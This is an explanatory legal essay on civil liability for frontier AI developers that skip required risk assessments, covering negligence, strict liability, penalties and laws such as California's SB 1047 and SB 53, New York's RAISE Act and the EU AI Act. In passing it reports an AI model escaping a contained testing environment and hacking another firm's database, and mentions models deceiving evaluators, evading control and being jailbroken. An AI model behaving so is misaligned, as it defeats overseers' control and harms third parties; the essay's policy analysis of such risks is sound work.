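# Civil liability for AI developers who skip required risk assessments

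## Required risk assessments and the basics of civil liability

Civil liability is a legal duty to pay money for harming someone or breaking a rule, enforceable in court without a criminal trial. It already applies to companies that build artificial intelligence, as it does to careless drivers and surgeons. In 2023, several proposals addressed frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The proposals would have required these developers to carry out a risk assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, and to pay for harm the model caused. California and New York have since enacted their own statutes on frontier models. All such schemes raise the question of what should happen to a developer that releases a model without the assessment.

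### What a risk assessment examines

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, describes risk assessments in detail. It recommends that developers look for dangerous abilities both during training and immediately after it, because nobody designs a model's abilities one by one. Developers train a model on vast amounts of text, some of its abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow, and the range of possible tasks is too wide for anyone to test them all.

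Part of the assessment covers the harm a model could do through misuse or on its own, such as helping a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a damaging cyberattack, or evading human control. Testers choose a behaviour they do not want to see and try to draw it out of the model, often by red-teaming, which means attacking the model as an adversary would. They also need a baseline, because a model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find adds little danger. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025, based on its biological tests, that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.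 In June 2026 the company reported that one model had reached that point.

The assessment also covers controllability, or how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. Testers check whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether users can get around the refusals with cunningly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and whether the model can deceive its evaluators about its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues expected these tests to be harder than tests for dangerous capabilities.

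Then come the safeguards, because the results are supposed to determine how the developer releases the model, if at all. The white paper sketches a scale:

- Where testers find no severe risk, the model needs no special restrictions.
- Where the result is uncertain, the developer watches the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months.
- Where some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds protections such as identity checks on users, limits on further training by customers and bans on certain applications, and tests whether those protections work.
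- Where nobody can contain a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model.

According to Ramakrishnan, Anthropic delayed the public release of a model in 2026 because the model was extraordinarily good at hacking. It first gave access to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure.

Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to check the developer's work, with enough time and model access to do it properly, since a shallow audit can create false confidence. They also want the developer to repeat a lighter version of the assessment after release, for instance every three months, because users keep finding new ways to improve a model's performance.

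Even a careful assessment misses some risks. Ramakrishnan points out that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities may become clear only after release. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone can then copy and alter them. An assessment just before release can also come too late, since a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. A required assessment can therefore at most lower the probability of harm, and its value depends on the size of that reduction.

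### Why a developer might skip it

Few people in the field seem to object to risk assessments in principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed at least somewhat that the leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment. But an assessment takes staff, computing power and, above all, time, during which a rival may release first. A developer that finds a danger must then take more time to fix it.

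Competition can spread the problem from one company to another. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* of a contagion effect, in which one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentive to be careful. A laboratory that tests for two months while its competitor tests for two weeks may lose customers to that competitor, and most of the people the longer test protects will never know they were at risk.

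Industry insiders told Axios that the race for supremacy in AI may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that researchers and employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. The companies dispute the implication. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own detriment, and cited delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. Most of this evidence is anonymous testimony about fears, and none of it documents a skipped assessment, but it does show why a legislature might hesitate to let developers alone decide whether to assess risks.

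### Supervision before harm, liability after it

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three points at which the law can push a developer towards caution. It can set safety practices in advance, punish a developer that fails to follow them even if nothing has gone wrong, or make the developer pay after someone is harmed. With restaurants, for example, a health inspector can close a filthy kitchen before anyone falls ill, and a diner who gets food poisoning can sue afterwards.

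Supervision means that a public authority checks the developer before harm occurs. The authority might demand documents, inspect premises, order audits and publish the names of companies that break the rules. Under the strictest form of supervision, the developer cannot lawfully release a model until the authority grants a licence. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They add that licensing release alone might not be enough, since thieves can steal a model before its release. They also say that governments should reserve licensing for the activities with the highest risk.

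A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even though no official has to approve its model and no court acts until an injured person brings a claim. The reason is stronger the more likely victims are to sue, win and collect. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Weil, explains the underlying economics: people and companies feel freer to take risks when they do not bear the costs of those risks.

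### The four elements of negligence

Most claims for accidental harm fall under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so its details vary by state. The most general tort claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

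The person who sues (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove four things against the person or company sued (the defendant). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) uses the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash:

- Duty: the defendant owed the victim a certain level of care. Motorists owe reasonable care to pedestrians and to other drivers.
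- Breach: the defendant fell short of that level, here by looking at the phone.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the connection between the two is direct enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Typically this excludes injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated.
- Damage: the victim suffered an injury that the law recognises, usually to body or property.

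Courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses, such as lost revenue. This limits compensation for cyberattacks, which can stop a business from trading without damaging anything it owns.

In one hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, which resembles a skipped assessment, a company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to develop a computer worm that does millions of dollars' worth of damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or with a properly safeguarded one. The company owed reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the owners of the infected machines can sue even if they never bought anything from it. They would argue that the company breached this duty by releasing the model without the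 evaluation and safeguards. If a safety statute had required the evaluation, their case would be stronger, because courts often treat a violation of such a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

Causation is harder to prove because a criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the damage. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant from liability for a third party's misuse if that misuse was unforeseeable, which AI companies will find hard to argue because they have publicly warned about misuse themselves. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even where the misuse was foreseeable, and states may well differ over AI in the same way.

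Courts also take a narrow view of breach. Weil observes that after a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have done. Weil infers that a developer that carries out all the standard tests and safety training will probably escape liability when someone defeats its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. On this reasoning, a statutory requirement to assess risks could matter a good deal, because it is much easier to show that a developer skipped a specific assessment than that it was unreasonable to release the model at all.

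### Strict liability, punitive damages and civil penalties

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took all reasonable care. For example, someone who blasts rock with dynamite must compensate a passer-by hit by the rubble. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, but not carelessness. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which they identify by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. They also apply a partly strict rule to sellers of defective products, but whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled.

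Weil would treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Ramakrishnan objects that such a general rule would reach too far. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, Ramakrishnan argues, making the developer pay for the theft would discourage it from offering a useful teacher. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession. A developer that has published its model's weights could rely on that second rule.

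Ordinary damages compensate for a loss, so a defendant who carelessly destroys $3,000 of property owes $3,000. A court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. A man who deliberately punches a stranger, for example, may owe punitive damages as well as the dental bill. Mere carelessness is not enough. *Punitive Damages*, a page on Louisiana State University's law site, gives the usual standard as conduct that is intentionally harmful or grossly negligent. A developer that overlooked one test in a long series would probably not meet that standard. The risk of punitive damages would be much greater if its managers had read an internal warning, cancelled the assessment and released the model anyway. Statutes and the Constitution may limit the amount.

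A civil penalty is money owed to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. For example, a driver owes a parking fine even if the car was in nobody's way. Civil penalties are attractive for skipped assessments because the authority needs to prove only the omission and can act the next day. However, the money goes to the state, so a penalty by itself does not compensate anyone harmed later.

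### A worked example

Suppose that a statute requires a developer to assess, before release, whether its model can aid cyberattacks. The assessment and the fixes it prompts cost $100 million, including the cost of delay. The developer has enough money to pay at most $40 billion in damages. All the figures are invented, and for simplicity the harm consists only of losses that a court could compensate.

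Two cases differ in the size of the possible attack and in its probability. The expected harm is the size multiplied by the probability.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the attack happens | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Probability without the assessment | 1% | 0.1% |
| Probability with the assessment | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Expected harm without the assessment | $200 million | $500 million |
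| Expected harm with the assessment | $80 million | $200 million |
| Expected saving to society | $120 million | $300 million |
| Cost of the assessment and fixes | $100 million | $100 million |

The assessment is worth making in both cases. It leaves society $20 million better off in Case A and $200 million better off in Case B, though a modest rise in testing costs would wipe out the gain in Case A. But the developer pays the whole cost of the assessment, while the savings go to the people an attack would have hurt. With no liability and no penalty, a developer that considered only its own money would skip the assessment in both cases. Liability is meant to make the developer pay for the victims' losses. In Case A, the developer has enough money to pay for all of the harm. In Case B, the harm is more than twelve times what the developer can pay, so lawyers would call the developer "judgment-proof".

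## What was proposed in 2023 and what became law

None of the main proposals of 2023 expressly made a developer liable for skipping a risk assessment, although two came close. In 2024 California's legislature combined the ideas behind those two in one bill, which the governor vetoed. Current laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose a civil penalty or fine for a missing assessment, but none gives people harmed by an AI model a right to sue.

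### Supervision without liability

In a July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a regulator enforce the risk assessments they described. The regulator could fine companies that broke the rules and, in the worst cases, shut them out of the market. Their example of a worst case is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars' worth of damage, while ignoring the required standards and the regulator's explicit instructions. They also cite a US statute that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission ban people from running listed companies.

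The white paper does not propose civil liability for skipping an assessment or for causing harm. It mentions liability only in a footnote about narrow models, such as a model built to find toxic compounds. According to the footnote, courts can more easily hold the developer of such a model liable because someone who builds a tool for finding poisons intends the danger or at least foresees it, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model usually does neither.

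In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues write that they wanted to regulate only models that could do such serious harm that remedies after the event, such as damages, would be insufficient. This may be why they left out liability. That is a good reason to want a supervisor, but liability can still help, because the prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful even if the damages would be too small to make up for a catastrophe.

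They also worried that premature rules could lock in poor standards, and that a supervisor with too few experts could end up serving the companies it oversees. To spare small developers, they suggested exempting models trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ computing operations. Training a model at that threshold would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing power alone. American legislators later used the same threshold.

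### Testing and liability side by side

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short outline for a federal law. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. It would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body and hold a licence. To qualify, they would need programmes for risk management, data governance, incident reporting and testing before deployment, so a developer that skipped the testing would put its licence at risk. The oversight body could audit the companies.

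Under a separate heading, the senators proposed that the oversight body, and victims through private rights of action, could hold companies liable when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that courts recognise. Harm triggers this liability, so nobody could sue a developer for skipping tests if no one was hurt, and passing every test would not stop a victim from suing. The outline leaves open whether a missing test would help a victim win and whether the victim would have to prove fault. It also says that Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, should not protect AI companies.

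The following month, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 researchers, took a similar approach. It called for regulators to have access to advanced models before deployment, so that they could check for abilities such as copying themselves, breaking into computer systems or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. The regulator does the evaluation in this scheme, so the developer's equivalent of skipping an assessment would be denying the regulator access.

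Bengio and colleagues also wrote that regulators should hold developers and owners of frontier models legally accountable for harm "that can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". This standard is much closer to negligence than to strict liability. An evaluation before deployment would bear on what was foreseeable. If testers had seen a model break into a computer system, its developer could hardly claim that a later break-in was unforeseeable. But Bengio and colleagues did not draw this connection or propose liability for skipping an evaluation. For exceptionally capable future models, they relied on stronger supervision, including development licences and the power to pause development.

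### Two proposals that came close

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) in April, three weeks after its open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the riskiest AI experiments. The brief recommends that accredited outside auditors certify powerful general-purpose models before deployment. Auditors would grant the certificate only if the developer could show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclosed those that remained. The institute also wanted governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, so that a developer that skipped the assessment could not lawfully train the model.

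The Future of Life Institute wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. If a developer had authorised another company to deploy its system, the two could be jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim could collect the full sum from either. The brief also argues that a liability framework should impose "a financial cost for failing to exercise necessary diligence" in identifying and reducing risks, which comes close to a penalty for skipping an assessment.

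Assessments are meant to identify risks. But the institute did not specify how large the cost should be, who should collect it or whether a developer would owe it before anyone was harmed. Under strict liability, two developers that cause the same harm pay the same damages, even if only one had its model audited. The developer that skipped the audit pays more only if it causes harm more often. To make it pay specifically for skipping the audit, a legislature would have to add something, such as a civil penalty or higher damages.

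In November, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, addressed a forum on liability convened by the Senate majority leader. In *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) recommended that Congress impose duties on developers to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse and for unexpected capabilities, including the ability to act without human direction. Congress would set minimum standards, and a qualified agency would update them.

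Arnold also wanted strict liability for a list of especially serious harms:

- attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- harm from a model that acts on its own, for instance by copying itself out of the developer's control, altering itself, spreading or pursuing its own goals.

Having tested its model would not change whether a developer was liable for harms on this list. For other harms, such as ordinary fraud, the duty to test could matter more, because the victim might have to show that the developer did something wrong.

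Arnold came close to making that connection. The statement treats liability law as able to create duties before release, and recommends heavier duties for harm that is difficult to contain or repair. A developer that broke such a duty would presumably have to answer for it in a civil case, but Arnold did not specify a consequence for skipping a test. For a different problem, the theft or open publication of model weights, the statement describes how Congress could combine strict liability with a safe harbour that developers could apply for. The same design could work for assessments, though Arnold did not suggest it.

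### The bill that joined them

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, combined a required risk assessment with a claim for damages. The legislature passed it in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some models derived from them. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance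 every year.

California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules for damages, punitive damages or a court order to stop the violation. The attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The civil penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so skipping the assessment would not by itself have led to this penalty.

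The bill also required courts to consider certain factors when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how rigorously it had investigated and evaluated its model's risks. A skipped assessment would therefore have counted against the developer both as a violation and as evidence of carelessness. But the bill gave victims no new right to sue, so they would have had to bring an ordinary tort claim or hope that the attorney general would act.

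Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill's scope, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not reject the idea of making developers pay, and even called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three later state bills and found that all of them departed from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

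### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), exactly a year after the veto. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

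AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statute counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

SB 53 holds developers to risk assessments they design themselves, rather than to a list of tests set by law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen colleagues, supports this approach because the companies hold much of the expertise and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date. The state therefore trusts developers to choose their methods, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier*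 (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, likewise calls required transparency the right starting point. However, a developer with a vague framework has less to violate. Leaving out a biological weapons test is a violation if the framework promises one before every release, but the state has a harder case if the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations".

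SB 53's penalty provision, which Public.Law reproduces as section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, covers a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report a serious incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in this one respect, because it allows a penalty even if nobody has been harmed.

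Most of the other changes went in the developers' favour. Legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments also removed independent audits, due to start in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. A young company with a very capable model but modest sales can therefore escape the main duties.

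Developers must also assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, so someone harmed by a model in internal use could not use a public records request to find out what the developer had known.

SB 53 does not give injured members of the public a claim. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalty, though unlike the New York and Illinois laws, SB 53 does not expressly rule out private actions. Employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers. An injured member of the public has to sue under ordinary tort law and persuade the court that the violation shows negligence.

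SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's database (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's reporting category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and a stolen password or a copied database causes neither. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill intended to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

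### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026) still shows the original penalty section, under which the attorney general could seek up to $10 million. But Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 only on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the two states at first differed markedly on definitions, duties and penalties, and how the amendment quickly brought New York closer to California's approach.

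The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to disclose summaries of their risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies two important differences from California's law. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, which is $2 million more than California can, and its regulators can write detailed rules, while California's officials can only recommend that the legislature make changes. The power to write rules may matter more than the larger fine, because regulators could use it to specify what an adequate disclosure contains.

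Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the attorney general enforces them. Neither state lets private parties sue under its act.

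Illinois is also the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, an independent third party must check a large developer's compliance every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This revives part of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal, but the effect is much weaker because the institute's auditors would have decided whether a model could go on the market. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the act, so a model may have been in use for months before the auditor finds that an assessment was missing.

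More states may follow the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union requires the assessment more directly. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against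 theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including American ones.

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for a report on the model's risks around the time of release. A developer that does not sign the code must still meet the Act's duties and cannot avoid them by writing a less demanding framework of its own.

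The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Victims can complain to a public authority under the EU AI Act, but the Act does not entitle them to damages. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for damages easier but withdrew it in 2025, so victims must rely on other European and national liability law.

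### What a skipped assessment could cost

| Law | Assessment duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow a published framework of the developer's own; publish summaries of assessments | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | It creates no such right |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No, expressly barred |
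| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No, expressly barred |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate and test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, only under other laws |

In the example above, the assessment and the fixes it prompts cost $100 million. A developer that skipped them might violate SB 53 by breaking its own framework, leaving the summary out of its published report and perhaps making a false statement about its testing. But the penalties for even ten violations would total at most $10 million. If the developer considered only the penalties, it would save at least $90 million by skipping the assessment, even if it were certain to be caught.

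SB 1047's much larger penalty would not have changed this calculation by itself. In Case A, an attack has a 1% probability if the developer skips the assessment. If the maximum penalty of $100 million applied only after an attack, the expected penalty would be $1 million. An imminent threat could also have triggered the penalty, which would raise the figure somewhat. Most of the deterrent would still have had to come from damages.

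The European fine is large enough to matter even if nobody is harmed. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the assessment costs €100 million, skipping it loses money on average once the chance of the maximum fine exceeds one in six. That chance depends on whether the Commission notices the omission and is willing to impose the maximum.

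## What the law could attach to a skipped assessment

No law on frontier models yet lets a victim sue because a developer skipped an assessment, but a legislature could make the omission matter in a lawsuit in several ways. Suppose a statute requires developers to test, before release, whether a model can aid cyberattacks, and one developer runs no tests. A criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers. Doctors who cannot open a patient's records give her the wrong drug, and she is injured.

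In an ordinary negligence case, the patient would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The legislature could change her case in five ways:

- Negligence per se: the court treats the violation of the statute as a failure to take reasonable care.
- A presumption: the court accepts that the developer was at fault, that the model was defective or that the omission caused the injury, unless the developer proves otherwise.
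- Conditional strict liability: the developer pays for harm its model causes, however careful it was in other respects, because it skipped the assessment.
- Extra damages or personal liability: the developer owes more than the patient lost, or its directors owe damages themselves.
- Loss of a safe harbour: the developer gives up a protection from liability that the assessment would have earned.

### Negligence per se

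Under negligence per se, the patient does not have to prove that a careful developer would have tested the model. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the doctrine applies only if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the class of people it aims to protect. It does not apply if the defendant had a valid excuse for violating the statute.

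Law students learn the type-of-harm test from *Gorris v Scott*, an English case from 1874. A shipowner carried sheep on deck without the pens the law required, and the sea washed them overboard. The owner of the sheep sued and lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading among the animals, even though pens would also have kept them on the ship.

The hospital patient would probably pass both tests, since the statute targets cyberattacks and protects the public at large. She would fail the type-of-harm test if the same model had talked her into stopping her medication. If a statute defines the risk by mass casualties or very large losses, as SB 53 does, the developer can also argue that the legislature did not intend to cover harm to one patient.

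The effect of a violation also varies by state. In some, a violation proves that the defendant was careless. California law presumes carelessness, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. In other states, the violation is only evidence for the jury to weigh.

Courts have sometimes refused to infer carelessness from a missing formality. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that treatment by a chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine had left her paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, and that she had to show the treatment itself was negligent. A developer could argue that an untested model is not necessarily a badly made one. New York's legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice, making the lack of a licence initial evidence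 of negligence. A legislature could add a one-sentence provision that treats a missing risk assessment the same way.

Such a sentence would be especially useful where a statute bars private suits, as New York's and Illinois's do. Without it, a developer could argue that the legislature did not want violations to count in private cases at all.

Negligence per se is attractive because courts already know how to use it. But it mostly helps the patient prove breach, where her case was already strong, because a developer that ran no tests would struggle to convince a jury that it was careful. She must still prove that the omission caused her injury.

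### Presumptions of fault, defect or causation

A plaintiff who cannot produce evidence on a required element normally loses. A presumption reverses this, so the defendant loses if neither side can prove the point. It helps plaintiffs most when the defendant holds most of the evidence, as an AI developer usually does.

American law already includes a presumption that penalizes a missing formality. Employers in California must carry insurance that pays injured workers. If an employer has none, an injured worker can sue it, and the law presumes that the employer's negligence caused the injury. An uninsured workshop may be safe, so the presumption is partly a penalty for going without insurance.

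The European Commission proposed a presumption of causation for AI in 2022, in its AI Liability Directive. A victim would first have had to prove three things:

- The defendant was at fault because it broke a legal duty that directly aimed to prevent the damage.
- It was reasonably likely that this fault influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
- The system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the damage.

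The court would then have presumed that the fault caused the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. In the hospital case, the patient would have had to show that the developer broke its duty to test, that testing would plausibly have changed how the model answered the criminal, and that the model's answers led to her injury. The presumption would have covered only the step from the skipped test to the answers, but outsiders find that step the hardest to prove.

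The proposal also let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. The court could presume that a defendant who disobeyed had breached its duty of care. The Commission drafted the proposal before the AI Act contained rules for general-purpose models, so the directive would have needed changes to fit a frontier developer's duty to evaluate its models. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

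The European Union did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court must presume that a product was defective in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
- The victim shows that the product breaks mandatory safety requirements that aim to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.
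- The victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A skipped assessment fits the second situation best, though imperfectly, because the developer could argue that the AI Act's duty to evaluate a model concerns the developer's conduct and is not a safety requirement for the product. The first situation, withholding evidence, may help a claimant even less, because a developer that never tested its model has no report to withhold.

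If the victim establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That standard is objective, so a developer could not rely on ignorance caused by its own failure to test.

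Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. The patient could claim for her injury, but the hospital could not claim for its lost income.

In the United States, Ramakrishnan proposes a milder rule, which depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a missing assessment. A victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find the developer negligent, but would not have to. A malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Both definitions would cover a model that encourages a user to commit suicide.

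Ramakrishnan's reason is partly that independent experts are scarce. Many of the outsiders who test frontier models used to work for the companies that develop them, and some probably still own shares. Their organisations also depend on those companies for access to models. A victim may therefore obtain the developer's internal documents and still find nobody able and willing to explain them to a jury.

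The malfunction rule would help plaintiffs most when a model acts on its own. It would help the hospital patient less, because a model that gives a criminal working attack code has, in one sense, functioned well. She would have to argue that the public expects a model to refuse such a request.

The usual objection to presumptions of causation is that they make defendants pay for harm they did not cause, because a developer that ran no tests may be unable to show what the tests would have found. One reply is that the developer chose not to create that evidence, while the injured person had no say. This reply is strong when the developer deliberately skipped the assessment, but weaker if nobody could have designed a useful test at the time.

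Presumptions also leave some gaps in tort law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a great deal to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law currently offers the company no remedy. A court that presumed fault and causation could still dismiss the case unless it created a new duty, perhaps based on the federal law against computer hacking.

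### Conditional strict liability

Under conditional strict liability, the patient would have to prove that the law required an assessment, that the developer did not do one and that its model caused her injury. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that its safeguards were excellent or that the tests would have found nothing. Other developers would still be subject to ordinary negligence law.

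None of the current frontier AI laws contains this rule, though Arnold's 2023 proposal on model weights had a similar design.

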